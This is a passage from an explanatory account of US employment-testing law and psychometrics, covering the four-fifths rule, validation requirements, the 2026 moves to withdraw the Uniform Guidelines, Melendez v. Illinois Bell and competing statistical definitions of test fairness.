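In the second row, one hiring decision accounts for the whole gap. An employer filling seven jobs from two groups of five applicants cannot split them more evenly than four and three, and that split fails the rule. In the third row, the gap is only two percentage points, but it amounts to 200 people. With so many applicants, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 times.

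The two methods disagree because the ratio measures only the size of a gap, while z also depends on the number of applicants. The agencies allowed for this with exceptions in both directions. A gap that fails the four-fifths rule may not count if the numbers are small and the result is not statistically significant. In that case, the employer can look at a longer period or at results from similar workplaces. A gap that passes the rule may still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The Guidelines set no figure for practical significance, so it is unclear from them whether the 200 people in the third row are enough. The wording was unchanged in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024).

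The ratio also misses large differences in failure rates when pass rates are high. If 99% of one group and 80% of another pass a basic safety quiz, the ratio is 0.81 and the employer satisfies the rule, although members of the second group fail twenty times as often. For these reasons, the four-fifths rule is more useful for helping an agency decide which employers to examine than for defining discrimination, and the agencies presented it as a guide to their own enforcement.

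### What a validity study has to contain

If a test has adverse impact, the employer can defend it with criterion, content or construct evidence, the three kinds that psychologists recognised. The agencies also allowed new methods as the profession accepted them. Whatever the method, the employer should start by reviewing the job, normally through a formal job analysis, which Albemarle's psychologist had skipped.

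For a criterion study of its ability test, the insurance company would proceed roughly as follows.

1. It chooses a criterion that reflects important parts of the clerks' work. It can use error rates, output, absence or length of service without a full job analysis if it can show that they matter. If it uses supervisors' ratings, it has to write careful instructions, look for bias and keep the test scores from influencing the raters.
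2. It chooses people to study who resemble the applicants it could normally expect, including their race and sex as far as is feasible. It does not have to hire anyone just to make the study possible.
3. It correlates scores with the criterion. The test generally counts as related to the job if the correlation is significant at the 0.05 level, the same one-in-twenty standard as above.
4. It decides whether the result justifies the way it wants to use the test. A higher coefficient helps, and so does a criterion that covers more of the job. The greater the adverse impact, the more closely the agencies will look.

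The agencies set no minimum validity coefficient. That was sensible, because the usefulness of a given coefficient depends on the job and the number of applicants, but it made the rules rely heavily on statistical significance, which depends on sample size. With 60 clerks, the company would need a coefficient of about 0.25 to reach significance. With 1,000 clerks, 0.06 would be enough, although a test that weak is barely better than choosing at random. The agencies tried to address this by promising "close review" of tests with a low coefficient, a large sample and a large adverse impact. They also warned employers against trying many tests and reporting only the few that worked.

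The Guidelines require more than the Supreme Court did in *Washington v. Davis* when an employer uses training scores as its criterion. The employer also has to show that the training is relevant, either by comparing its content with the job or by showing that people who do well in training do well at work. Justice Brennan had wanted something close to this in his dissent.

A content study has to show that the test represents important parts of the job. Employers should also avoid testing for things that new workers learn in a brief orientation, if the test would have adverse impact. A clerk can pick up the company's filing codes in the first week, so there is little reason to reject applicants who do not know them.

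Construct evidence was the hardest to produce. The agencies expected it to require a series of studies, including criterion studies, so most employers could not use it to avoid studying whether a test predicted job performance.

How the employer uses the scores also matters. Evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify ranking applicants from the top down, if ranking has more adverse impact. Pass marks should normally match what employers can reasonably expect of people already doing the work. Under that standard, Duke Power would have had trouble defending pass marks that about half of all high school graduates would fail.

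The Guidelines also settled whether a company could test beginners for the jobs it might later give them, which *Griggs* had left open. A company can do this if most of those who stay will probably reach the higher job within a reasonable time, seldom more than five years, but not if people mainly learn the skills being tested in the jobs leading up to it.

### Fairness, alternatives and records

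An employer that runs a criterion study should also check whether the test is fair to each group, where it has enough people to do so. The agencies considered a test unfair if one group scores lower than another but does not do correspondingly worse on the job. Suppose Black clerks at the insurance company averaged ten points below white clerks on the test but processed claims just as accurately. The test would underestimate them, and the company would be turning away capable people. The agencies called fairness "a developing concept" and admitted that such a study needs more employees in a single job than most workplaces have. The Albemarle study could not have checked for fairness, because only four of its 105 workers were Black.

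The Guidelines place a heavier burden on employers than the courts do when it comes to finding alternatives. In a lawsuit, the rejected applicant has to find a less discriminatory alternative, but under the Guidelines the employer should look for one as part of its validity study. If two procedures are "substantially equally valid", the employer should use the one with less impact. It should also consider other ways of using the same test, such as a pass mark in place of a ranking. After a reasonable search, it can keep using a valid test until the study is due for review.

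Employers should keep figures on how their procedures affect men and women and five racial and ethnic groups, though those with many applicants can use a sample. If an employer keeps no figures, the agencies may infer adverse impact from their absence when the employer also has few members of a group in the job compared with the local labour market. If a procedure has adverse impact, the employer must also document the procedure's validity.

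Under the agencies' rules, an employer cannot show that a test is valid by citing its name, its popularity, the reputation of the test or its publisher, or testimonials from sellers, users or consultants. An employer may use a validity study done elsewhere, but it has to show that the jobs involve substantially the same major tasks, and it remains responsible if the evidence falls short. These rules were a considerable change for the testing industry, which had sold ready-made tests with "validated" on the brochure.

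The agencies soon had to explain the Guidelines, and in March 1979 they published a set of questions and answers, the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers to Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). Psychologists soon raised scientific objections to parts of the Guidelines, but the objections that now threaten them are legal.

### The Justice Department's opinion

In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. The Justice Department quotes the order's claim that disparate impact theory creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. This overstates the effect of the Guidelines, because a gap that passes the four-fifths rule ordinarily creates no presumption, and an employer can overcome one with a good study. The claim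 is stronger if it means that few employers can afford such a study.

In February 2026 EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law means, whether disparate-impact liability under Title VII was constitutional as the EEOC applied it. On 9 June, the office's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that it was not.

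The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race but does not guarantee equal outcomes. It adds that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so if employers face a lawsuit whenever outcomes differ, they have a reason to adjust their decisions by race to keep outcomes even, as New Haven did when it threw out its firefighters' exam. In the Office's view, the government may not push private employers into discrimination that it could not practise itself. The Office therefore reads Title VII as treating unequal effects only as a clue to hidden intent, and concludes that an employer should be liable only if its practice suggests a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

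From this it derives three limits:

- An employer has to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school graduation requirements are "presumptively job-related", and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability.
- The person suing has to prove that the particular practice caused the gap.
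- That person also has to prove that an alternative would have less impact and serve the employer equally well, taking cost into account.

In the earlier example, the insurance company's study of 60 clerks found a correlation of 0.15, which is not statistically significant. Under the Guidelines, the company would still need better evidence for a test that passes white applicants at twice the rate of Black applicants. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, it would not need the study at all, because a test of general ability is presumed to be related to clerical work.

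The same presumption would cover the diploma and aptitude test requirements that the Supreme Court ruled unlawful in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The Office of Legal Counsel addresses this by treating *Griggs* as a case with a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the company had segregated its jobs and introduced its new tests on the day Title VII took effect. The facts support that suspicion, but the Court did not rely on it.

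Much of the opinion's criticism of the Guidelines is about their detail. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 items of documentation that the agencies labelled "essential" for a criterion study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. The items include means, standard deviations and any statistical corrections. The Office quotes the law professor Gail Heriot's view that such requirements are "incomprehensible" to the typical employer. Any competent researcher would report many of these items, and an employer can leave one out if it explains why. Still, a small business could not produce this documentation without hiring a specialist.

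The Office of Legal Counsel also objects that the exemption for tests without adverse impact is of little use, because an employer has to count applicants by race to learn whether it qualifies. This is correct, and it is a real drawback of making impact the trigger. The Office is less fair when it claims that the Guidelines condemn any practice with an impact "unless the procedure has been validated." The rest of the sentence it quotes contains a narrow alternative, under which an employer that cannot carry out a study may "otherwise justify" its procedure under federal law.

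### The former officials' reply

On 1 July 2026, a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal calling the opinion "legally flawed". The law firm Husch Blackwell summarises it in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

Critics of the opinion argue that Title VII was never only about motive, because since 1964 its text has banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They add that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other Justice joined, and ignores how the majority in that case reconciled the ban on intentional discrimination with disparate impact. They also say the opinion offers no evidence that the established rules push employers into decisions based on race.

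Each side has some support on the last point. New Haven is a real example of what the Office of Legal Counsel fears, and the arithmetic of the four-fifths rule shows how an employer could make a test safe by changing six hiring decisions. But one city doesn't show that the practice is general, and *Ricci* and the 1991 Act's ban on adjusting scores by race had already barred the most direct ways of doing it.

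The opinion is weakest on the burden of proof, which the 1991 Act placed on the employer. If common tests are presumed to be job-related, the person suing has to prove that they aren't, which is close to the *Wards Cove* rule that the Act overturned. The Office of Legal Counsel also requires applicants to show a better alternative in order to win any claim, while under the Act they need to show one only after the employer has justified its test. The opinion is easier to defend on how strict the standard for justifying a test should be, because neither *Griggs* nor the Act settled that.

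The best support for the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion comes from voting rights law. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a section of the Voting Rights Act that Congress had written to cover discriminatory results applies only where circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The former officials answer that *Callais* was about drawing electoral districts by race and has no bearing on employment. A court could accept that distinction, but the Supreme Court has now narrowed one civil rights law in the same way the Office proposes to narrow Title VII. The opinion may therefore be better as a prediction of what the Court will do than as a description of what Title VII currently requires.

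### Withdrawal, one agency at a time

OPM, the government's personnel office and the successor to the Civil Service Commission, acted first by removing references to the Guidelines from its rules for federal hiring. Its interim rule took effect on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, and the public had 60 days to comment. Federal agencies must still use hiring practices that are job-related, professionally developed and grounded in a sound job analysis. As OPM describes them, these duties apply whether or not there is a gap between groups, whereas private employers must show that a test is job-related only when it has adverse impact.

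The EEOC has split its own withdrawal into two rules, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The first would rescind the Guidelines' interpretation of Title VII, including the instructions on validation. The agency planned to issue it in November 2026, effective January 2027, and did not invite public comment. The second would end the duty to keep records, but the EEOC must first propose it and consider comments.

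In October the EEOC sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It appears not to have issued a final rule by early December. Such reviews can be short. The EEOC's draft rule withdrawing its guidance on arrest and conviction records reached the White House on 6 October, according to Littler's *EEOC Preparing to Repeal Guidance on Use of Arrest and Criminal Records* (2026), and the agency revoked that guidance later that month, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*.

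The EEOC can withdraw only its own copy of the Guidelines, and it has acknowledged that other agencies may keep applying theirs. The Labor Department's version, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, was still in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) in mid-June 2026. For a while, at least, federal agencies may again take different positions on the same test, as they did before 1978.

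The recordkeeping rule has attracted less attention, but it may matter more to applicants. Proving adverse impact in court requires figures on who applied and who passed. If employers stop collecting those figures, a strong claim may be impossible to prove. The EEOC is also moving to end a 60-year-old requirement that larger employers report each year how many workers they have by race and sex, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Those reports cover current employees, not applicants, but they have been one of the few ways for outsiders to notice possible discrimination.

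### What remains in force

None of this changes Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel can guide federal agencies, but its opinions do not bind courts, and only Congress or the Supreme Court can remove disparate impact from the statute. The Justice Department told businesses that they could use aptitude tests and SAT scores "without fear" of violating Title VII merely because outcomes differ between groups. That statement is a reasonable guide to what the department will do, but it does not protect an employer from a rejected applicant who sues in a federal court that still follows *Griggs*, *Albemarle* and the 1991 Act.

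State law is moving the other way. SHRM, the personnel managers' association, reported in August 2026 that New York and New Jersey had recently expanded disparate impact liability and that Illinois and Maryland had written it into statute. California, Colorado, Massachusetts and Minnesota recognise it too. A company that hires nationwide will therefore find it hard to adopt the Justice Department's standard everywhere.

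Employers would, however, lose an agreed method for proving their case. The National Law Review calls the Guidelines a "safe harbor", which slightly overstates the protection, since a judge could always find a study inadequate. But an employer that followed them knew roughly what the EEOC and most courts would look for. Withdrawal would leave employers with the same duty to show that a test is job-related, but less idea of how much evidence is enough. Lynn Clements, a consultant interviewed by SHRM, expects validation to remain the strongest way to show business necessity. Consultants and law firms have an interest in saying so because they sell help with validation, but *Albemarle* supports her view, since psychologists would have recognised the faults of the validation study in that case without federal guidelines.

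It is unclear how much weight judges will give the Guidelines once the EEOC has disowned them. The "great deference" that Burger gave the agency's views in *Griggs* was already out of date, because the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright* (2024) to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges could still find the Guidelines persuasive, rely on earlier decisions that applied them, or turn to psychologists' own professional standards, which the agencies promised in 1978 to follow.

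## How did lawsuits change psychologists' standards and expert work?

When *Washington v. Davis* reached the Supreme Court in 1975, the leaders of the American Psychological Association's industrial-organizational division filed a brief that took neither side. They explained that because of *Griggs*, employers were turning to psychologists, some for new selection procedures and others for proof that their old ones were job-related. For the first time, psychologists' validation work had to satisfy judges as well as other psychologists, and the division thought judges often misunderstood it.

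The division had about 1,400 members, but many taught full time or worked for the government, so perhaps 200 to 300 could carry out a validation study for an employer. Blumrosen had predicted in 1972 that Title VII might become "a full-employment act for industrial psychologists", and the division told the Court that he had been right. The division found this embarrassing, because psychologists had tried for decades to convince employers that validation was worth the money.

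The shortage gave psychologists a practical reason to want a clear definition of adverse impact. As scientists, they would have liked to validate every procedure, but they conceded that most employers would pay for validation only where the law required it. They recommended a 1972 California rule that counted a gap as adverse impact only if it was statistically significant and the lower group's selection rate was under 80% of the other group's. Selection rates of 50% and 48% among 20,000 applicants would not have counted, because the lower rate is 96% of the higher one. The Uniform Guidelines later used the 80% figure for the four-fifths rule but let agencies act on some smaller gaps.

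### Ideals and checklists

The division's main complaint was that several courts had combined the profession's own testing standards with the EEOC's 1970 guidelines into a checklist, and had rejected good studies for missing an item. The American Psychological Association and two educational research associations had published the standards together since the 1950s. The 1974 edition, *Standards for Educational and Psychological Tests*, described its rules as ideals, some more important than others, and warned that "it is not written as law". But the EEOC's guidelines had referred employers to the previous edition for the details of a proper study, and in *Griggs* the Supreme Court had told judges to defer to the agency.

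The division's best evidence came from the EEOC's own senior psychologist, William Enneis, the main drafter of the 1970 guidelines. He testified in at least three cases that he knew of only three or four criterion studies that met all the requirements. The only one whose cost he knew covered some 200 bus drivers and cost about $400,000. Since nearly every study failed the requirements, they were little help in telling good studies from bad ones.

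Enneis also disagreed with several appeals courts that had read his guidelines as requiring employers to run a criterion study whenever one was feasible. He thought content evidence was quite acceptable in suitable cases even then, but nobody had put his testimony on the record in the cases where courts ruled otherwise.

The division wanted judges to follow Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge who had warned in 1973 that "the preferred method of today may be the rejected one of tomorrow". That is good advice about science, but it also suits a profession whose clients are mostly employers. If a psychologist only has to satisfy the intent of the standards, a rejected applicant will find it hard to show that any particular study is inadequate.

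The division did not defend every study, however. It agreed that Albemarle's deserved to be rejected. It also told the Court that nobody could yet judge the evidence for Test 21, the police entrance test in *Washington v. Davis*. The record contained no explanation of how the police academy had developed its curriculum, little description of the academy's exams and no reason for Test 21's pass mark of 40. The division accepted success in training as a legitimate criterion only if both the training and its exams reflected the job, and it asked for a full trial. The Court upheld the test without one, and so required less evidence than the psychologists did in that case.

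### Thin records and a familiar witness

The American Society for Personnel Administration (now SHRM) filed its own brief in the case on behalf of nearly 15,000 personnel managers. It thought judges could understand testing, just as they dealt with metallurgy in aviation cases, but had been given poor evidence. In the ten years since Title VII took effect, the Supreme Court had never seen a well-developed record on a test, not even in *Griggs* or *Albemarle*.

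The managers also complained that the same expert kept testifying about testing, and they listed about 30 cases, including *Griggs* and *Albemarle*. They did not name him, but they probably meant Richard Barrett, who had testified for the workers in *Griggs*. Rejected applicants probably relied on the same person because few psychologists were available and most of the paid work came from employers. The managers' concern about precedent was still reasonable, because if one expert's opinion goes unchallenged in a badly defended case, a later court may cite it as though it were settled law.

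They gave an example about how a test's validity coefficient relates to its usefulness. In a 1974 footnote, the federal appeals court in Boston endorsed the idea that usefulness is proportional to the square of the coefficient, so that a test with a coefficient of 0.20 would be only a quarter as useful as one with 0.40. The appeals court in Washington cited the footnote approvingly in the Test 21 case, although the psychologist Hubert Brogden had shown in 1946 that the idea was wrong for ordinary hiring.

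Brogden's point is easy to check. Measure scores and performance in standard deviations from their averages, and assume a straight-line relationship between them. A person's expected performance is then

expected performance = r × test score,

where r is the validity coefficient. If the people a company hires average one standard deviation above the mean on the test, they will average r standard deviations above the mean on performance. The gain is therefore half as large at 0.20 as at 0.40. The squared coefficient does have a meaning, since it gives the share of the variation in performance that scores account for, but it understates what an employer gains by hiring the top scorers.

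The managers wanted courts to treat job-relatedness as a question of fact, so each employer would have to prove it at trial. This would stop one court's mistake from spreading, but it would make the law less predictable. An employer could not be sure that a test was safe just because another employer had successfully defended it, and workers would have to pay for an expert in every case.

### What changed in the professional standards

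The division's leaders had already begun writing their own rules. In August 1974 they set up a committee under Robert Guion, the main author of that year's *Standards*, and Mary Tenopyr of AT&T. In June 1975 they approved its *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, which applied the general testing standards to hiring and promotion.

The *Principles* stated that it did not try to translate the law into technical terms. But within months, the division's leaders cited it throughout their Supreme Court brief and attached a copy, making it evidence of professional opinion. Its rule that a criterion "need not reflect actual job performance" and could come from training helped the police department's argument.

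Of the 28 people who wrote or reviewed the *Principles*, eleven worked at universities, ten at large companies such as Exxon, Lockheed and AT&T, and three at organisations that produced tests. Many of them therefore worked for companies that would have to meet the standard they were setting, though at least one reviewer, Barrett, had testified against an employer.

Both documents have gone through several editions, and litigation influenced some changes more clearly than others:

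| Edition | Main change | Connection with litigation |
|---|---|---|
| *Standards*, 1966 | Recognised three types of validity instead of four | None apparent, but the EEOC soon relied on this edition |
| *Standards*, 1974 | Set duties for test users as well as producers, and discussed fairness | Strong: the text mentions testing lawsuits |
| *Principles*, 1975 | Gave psychologists a guide to hiring and promotion | Strong |
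| *Standards*, 1985 | Treated validity as a single idea with several kinds of evidence | Weak: the change came mainly from theory |
| *Standards*, 1999, and *Principles*, 2003 | Described five sources of validity evidence | Weak |
| *Standards*, 2014, and *Principles*, 2018 | Made fairness as basic a requirement as validity and reliability | Indirect, through decades of public argument |

The 1985 *Standards* also contained two changes that look like responses to the courts. It warned that nobody could judge a test by using a checklist, a complaint the division had made ten years earlier. It also said that schools using tests to decide whether students graduate should have evidence that the students had a chance to learn the material, much as the appeals court had required of Florida in *Debra P.* in 1981. The timing suggests that the case led to this rule but doesn't prove it, because educators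 had their own reasons to want one.

Lawsuits also changed what psychologists studied. The division told the Court that Title VII had produced a considerable literature on how tests affect minority groups, and it cited more than a dozen works published since 1966. By 1974 the division's newsletter carried articles on recent court decisions, and a federal appeals court had asked the division for a brief in a case against Georgia Power.

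### Three kinds of validity or one?

The most important disagreement between psychologists and the federal rules is about what validity is. The 1966 *Standards* divided it into criterion, content and construct validity, and the Uniform Guidelines kept those types in 1978. By then psychologists were losing confidence in the division. In 1980 Guion mocked it as a holy trinity, because someone who failed to justify a test by one type of validity could always try the other two. In 1986 Frank Landy, another industrial psychologist, compared validation under this division to stamp collecting, because researchers gathered evidence to fill a labelled space instead of testing a hypothesis.

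The alternative was to treat validation as one argument about whether a score justifies a particular decision. Suppose the insurance company gives applicants for clerk jobs a typing test. Its argument might have four steps: clerks spend much of their day typing, the test resembles that typing, scores reflect typing skill and not familiarity with one make of keyboard, and people with higher scores process more claims. Evidence of any kind can support or weaken a step, and the argument is only as strong as its weakest step. If scores do depend on familiarity with the keyboard, a strong correlation between scores and claims processed is not enough to justify the test, because it may be turning away good typists who would adapt within a day.

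Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, gave the best-known statement of this view in 1989. He argued that assessing a test's validity includes considering the consequences of its use. But he held that a group's low pass rate counts against validity only if it results from a fault in the test, such as difficult wording unrelated to the job or the omission of an important skill.

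The two approaches can lead to different results. Suppose the insurance company has a careful job analysis, a study of 60 clerks that is too small to reach statistical significance, and several good studies from other insurers. Together, these might make a reasonable case under the single-argument view. The Guidelines would require the company to choose a type of validity and meet its separate requirements, and the company might fail whichever type it chose.

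The unified view is better science, but it leaves more to the expert's judgment, so the older approach has some merit as a legal rule. A judge can find out whether an employer analysed the job or whether a correlation was significant. The judge will find it harder to decide whether an overall argument is persuasive, particularly when the person making it works for one of the parties.

Courts have sometimes applied the categories flexibly. In *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1980), the federal appeals court in New York considered a police exam that tested abilities such as remembering details and filling in forms. The Guidelines did not let employers rely mainly on content evidence for a test of mental processes, and a strict reading could have covered these abilities. Judge Jon Newman treated the difference between content and construct as a matter of degree and accepted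 content evidence as suitable. The city still lost because its evidence did not justify its pass mark or its ranking of candidates by small differences in score.

### Why the law fell behind the science

In *Employment Discrimination Law and Industrial Psychology* (2012), the sociologist Robin Stryker and two colleagues, Docka-Filipek and Wald, try to explain how the law and the science came to disagree after influencing each other so much. They distinguish several ways in which courts use research. A court can use a study to settle a fact in one case, such as whether Albemarle's tests predicted performance at its mill. It can also use research as "social authority", a reason for adopting a legal rule. The second use has a longer-lasting effect because later judges follow the rule as precedent and extend it by analogy.

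Law also influences science, since an established legal rule creates work for scientists and helps set their research agenda. But lawyers look to earlier decisions for authority, while scientists expect new findings to replace old ones. A rule that reflected good science when a court adopted it can therefore remain in force after the science has changed.

The 1975 briefs support much of this account, which would predict both the demand for validation studies and the new research on minority groups. The personnel managers also described a theory that had spread in the 1960s, that a test could be valid for white workers but not for Black workers. Better-designed studies had since found little evidence for it, yet more than one court had treated it almost as law. Old editions of the *Standards* also remained in legal use. When the Supreme Court described the accepted methods of validation in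 *Washington v. Davis*, it cited the 1966 edition, although the 1974 edition had replaced it. The Uniform Guidelines name the 1974 edition, which psychologists have since replaced three times.

Precedent cannot be the whole explanation. The agencies could have revised the Guidelines at any time without a court overruling itself, but they left them almost unchanged for 48 years, possibly in part because a revision would have reopened the political argument over testing. Precedent probably contributed too, because new wording would have made decades of rulings on the old wording less useful to everyone who relied on them.

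In a 2011 debate in the journal *Industrial and Organizational Psychology*, Michael McDaniel, Sven Kepes and George Banks called the Guidelines a detriment to personnel selection. They wrote that the rules had substantial influence but were "inaccurate and inconsistent with professional practice", partly because pooled studies had undermined the idea that each workplace needed its own evidence that a test worked. They wanted psychologists' professional bodies to press the government for rules based on current science.

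Several replies, including *Better the Devil You Know* and *Be Careful What You Wish For*, defended the Guidelines on practical grounds. Richard Tonowski, the EEOC's chief psychologist, wrote *The Uniform Guidelines and Personnel Selection* (posted online in 2015) in a personal capacity. He argued that revising the rules would not necessarily resolve his colleagues' concerns and would create new complications. He thought both the problem and its solution lay with the psychological profession.

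McDaniel and his colleagues were right that the Guidelines were out of date, since they still used three types of validity 26 years after the *Standards* abandoned them. But Tonowski had a good answer on the remedy, because the Guidelines already let employers use new methods once the profession accepted them. A federal agency could hardly write a rule about what a study proved if psychologists could not agree on it, and a lawsuit in Chicago had already shown how widely they could disagree.

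### *Melendez v. Illinois Bell*

In 1988 Carmelo Melendez applied to Illinois Bell, a telephone company, to be an assistant manager of urban affairs. The job involved dealing with Chicago's Latino community in English and Spanish. Melendez had a college degree and did well in a structured interview, but scored below the pass mark of 196 on the Basic Scholastic Aptitude Test, a one-hour exam of verbal and mathematical ability. He sued under Title VII as well as an older civil rights statute and the federal age discrimination law, according to the appeals court's opinion (Flaum, 1996).

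Bryant and Siegel (2010), a psychologist and a lawyer, describe the evidence in *Junk Science, Test Validity, and the Uniform Guidelines for Personnel Selection Procedures*. They are openly hostile to Illinois Bell's statistics but report enough figures for a reader to check some of their criticisms. In 1987 and 1988, 344 of 395 white applicants passed the test (87%), compared with 50 of 94 Latino applicants (53%). The Latino pass rate was 61% of the white rate, so the company had to show that the test was job-related.

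Its evidence was much better than Albemarle's. Psychologists at AT&T, Illinois Bell's former parent company, had developed the test in the late 1970s and studied it twice. The first study covered 229 managers at eight locations, whose supervisors rated them on 13 aspects of their work. The second followed 286 applicants for management jobs, whose supervisors rated them a year later on 15 aspects. The test's correlation with overall job performance was 0.38 in the first study and 0.21 in the second. Both correlations were statistically significant.

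One of Bryant and Siegel's best objections concerns the first study. The psychologists chose questions that correlated with supervisors' ratings of a group of managers, then calculated the finished test's validity using the same managers. A test built this way will nearly always look good in that group. The correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.21 in the second study, as one would expect, although the company may also have hired few low scorers by then, which would lower the correlation too.

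Another objection is that the two studies included at least 109 significance tests. At the usual 0.05 level, chance alone would produce about five significant results. This is a fair warning, but in the second study, 12 of the 30 correlations for white and Black employees were significant. Those results are not independent, because supervisors who like an employee tend to rate that employee highly on everything, but chance is still unlikely to explain all 12.

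The evidence for Latino applicants was far weaker. The first study included only 16 Hispanic managers and reported no separate results for them. In the second, the 15 correlations for Latinos averaged 0.09, and only one was significant, even on the more lenient of two common tests. Bryant and Siegel conclude that the test predicted Latinos' performance no better than chance. The results show only that the company had no good evidence that the test worked for Latinos, but that was enough for Illinois Bell to lose because it had the burden of proof.

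The company could point to the stronger correlation for all employees together, but combining groups can create a correlation that does not exist within any of them. Take two groups of equal size, and suppose one averages a standard deviation lower than the other on both the test and supervisors' ratings. Even if scores predict nothing within either group, the correlation for everyone together will be

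r = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20.

The 0.25 comes entirely from the difference between the groups' averages, and 1.25 is the total variation once the groups are combined. In AT&T's first study, the combined correlation was higher than both the correlation for white managers and the one for Black managers on six of the 13 ratings. The combined figure could still be right if the groups really differed in performance, but supervisors' bias would produce the same pattern, and a combined correlation cannot show which explanation is correct.

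Bryant and Siegel also use the measure that the personnel managers had objected to in 1975. They square the average correlation for white managers in the first study and report that the test predicts about 2% of the variation in their ratings. The arithmetic is right, but the squared figure makes the test sound weaker than it would be in use. An employer's expert could use the same result to say that the test provides 13% of the gain from a perfect test. Both descriptions use accepted statistics, so *Daubert* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told federal judges to exclude expert testimony based on unreliable methods, would not settle the disagreement.

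The trial judge ruled in 1994 that the test was invalid for hiring Latinos and discriminated against them, and the appeals court affirmed the decision in 1996. AT&T had close ties to the profession. When the division published the *Principles* in 1975, its president, Donald Grant, and the document's co-author, Tenopyr, both worked at AT&T.

The case supports Tonowski's view that better federal rules would not have been enough. The Guidelines' definition of an unfair test refers only to "a measure" of job performance, so it is unclear whether a difference between groups on one of 15 ratings would justify a difference in their scores. Bryant and Siegel blame the Guidelines for allowing such arguments, but they found similar ambiguities in the *Standards* and the *Principles*.

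## How did the dispute over fair tests change the way bias is measured?

When Carmelo Melendez sued Illinois Bell, psychologists had been arguing for more than twenty years about how to tell whether a test treats two groups fairly. Title VII banned discrimination but gave no method for recognising it in test scores. A group's lower average might come from a flaw in the test, or from unequal schooling that also affected job performance, and an employer could defend the test only in the second case. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes how the Civil Rights Act set off a search for a formula for fairness that lasted from about 1966 to 1976.

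The search was politically urgent. In 1969 the new Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized tests, and in 1974 the NAACP demanded one on any test that had not been corrected for cultural bias. Defenders of testing replied that interviews would be more subjective.

In 1966, Robert Guion, later the main author of the 1974 *Standards*, defined discrimination as unfair when people with equal probabilities of success on the job had unequal probabilities of being hired. But an employer can't observe an applicant's probability of success, only whether the people it hired succeeded.

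### Cleary's rule and Thorndike's rule

In 1968, Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the publisher of the SAT college admissions test, proposed a definition of test bias that researchers could check. They would fit a single line for all test takers that best predicts the outcome of interest, such as college grades, from test scores. Under her definition, the test is biased for a group if its members consistently do better or worse than the line predicts. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges, identifying Black students from admissions records, an NAACP list and class photographs, and found little evidence of bias.

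The psychologist Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness depends on how an institution uses the scores. He wanted pass marks set so that each group's selection rate is proportional to the share of its members who would reach a given level of performance. Cole's *Bias in Selection* gives the example of two groups in which 50% and 80% of people can succeed. Under Thorndike's rule, the groups' selection rates should have the same 50 to 80 ratio.

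The two rules can disagree about the same test. Suppose the insurance company's test for clerks has a validity coefficient of 0.30 and one prediction line serves both groups. Scores and performance follow the bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If the groups' average scores differ by one standard deviation, their average performance differs by only

0.30 × 1 = 0.30 standard deviations.

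The company sets its pass mark at the higher-scoring group's average score and counts anyone whose performance is above that group's average as a success. In the higher-scoring group, 50% pass and 50% would succeed. In the lower-scoring group, 16% pass, although 38% would succeed.

The test meets Cleary's rule because a given score predicts the same performance for everyone. But the company breaks Thorndike's rule because it passes fewer than half as many people from the lower-scoring group as could do the job. The rules conflict because the test predicts performance only weakly. If it predicted performance perfectly, the groups would differ by a full standard deviation on both measures, 16% of the lower-scoring group would succeed, and the rules would agree.

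The company could satisfy Thorndike's definition by lowering the pass mark for the lower-scoring group by 0.70 standard deviations. It would then accept some people from that group while rejecting people from the other group whose predicted performance was better. Thorndike recognised that fairness to individuals and fairness to groups, defined in these ways, would "always be in conflict".

### Why nobody found the right formula

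Other psychologists soon added rules. In 1973, Cole proposed that people who would succeed in the job should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. The same year, Robert Linn described, but did not recommend, a rule that the same share of those selected from each group should succeed. The table applies each rule to the insurance company's test, keeping the higher-scoring group's pass rate at 50%. In that group, 60% of the people who pass the test would succeed in the job, and 60% of the people who would succeed in the job pass the test.

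| What the company makes equal | Lower-scoring group's pass rate | Share of its passers who would succeed | Share of its potential successes who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate among those who pass (Linn) | 9% | 60% | 15% |
| The pass mark (consistent with Cleary) | 16% | 56% | 23% |
| Ratio of passes to potential successes (Thorndike) | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| A capable applicant's chance of passing (Cole) | 48% | 48% | 60% |
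| The pass rate | 50% | 47% | 62% |

Every row except the one with a common pass mark requires a different mark for each group. Congress banned this practice for racial groups in 1991. The table also shows why Cole found her rule attractive. Compared with a common pass mark, her rule more than doubles a capable applicant's chance of passing, while the success rate among those who pass from the lower-scoring group falls only from 56% to 48%.

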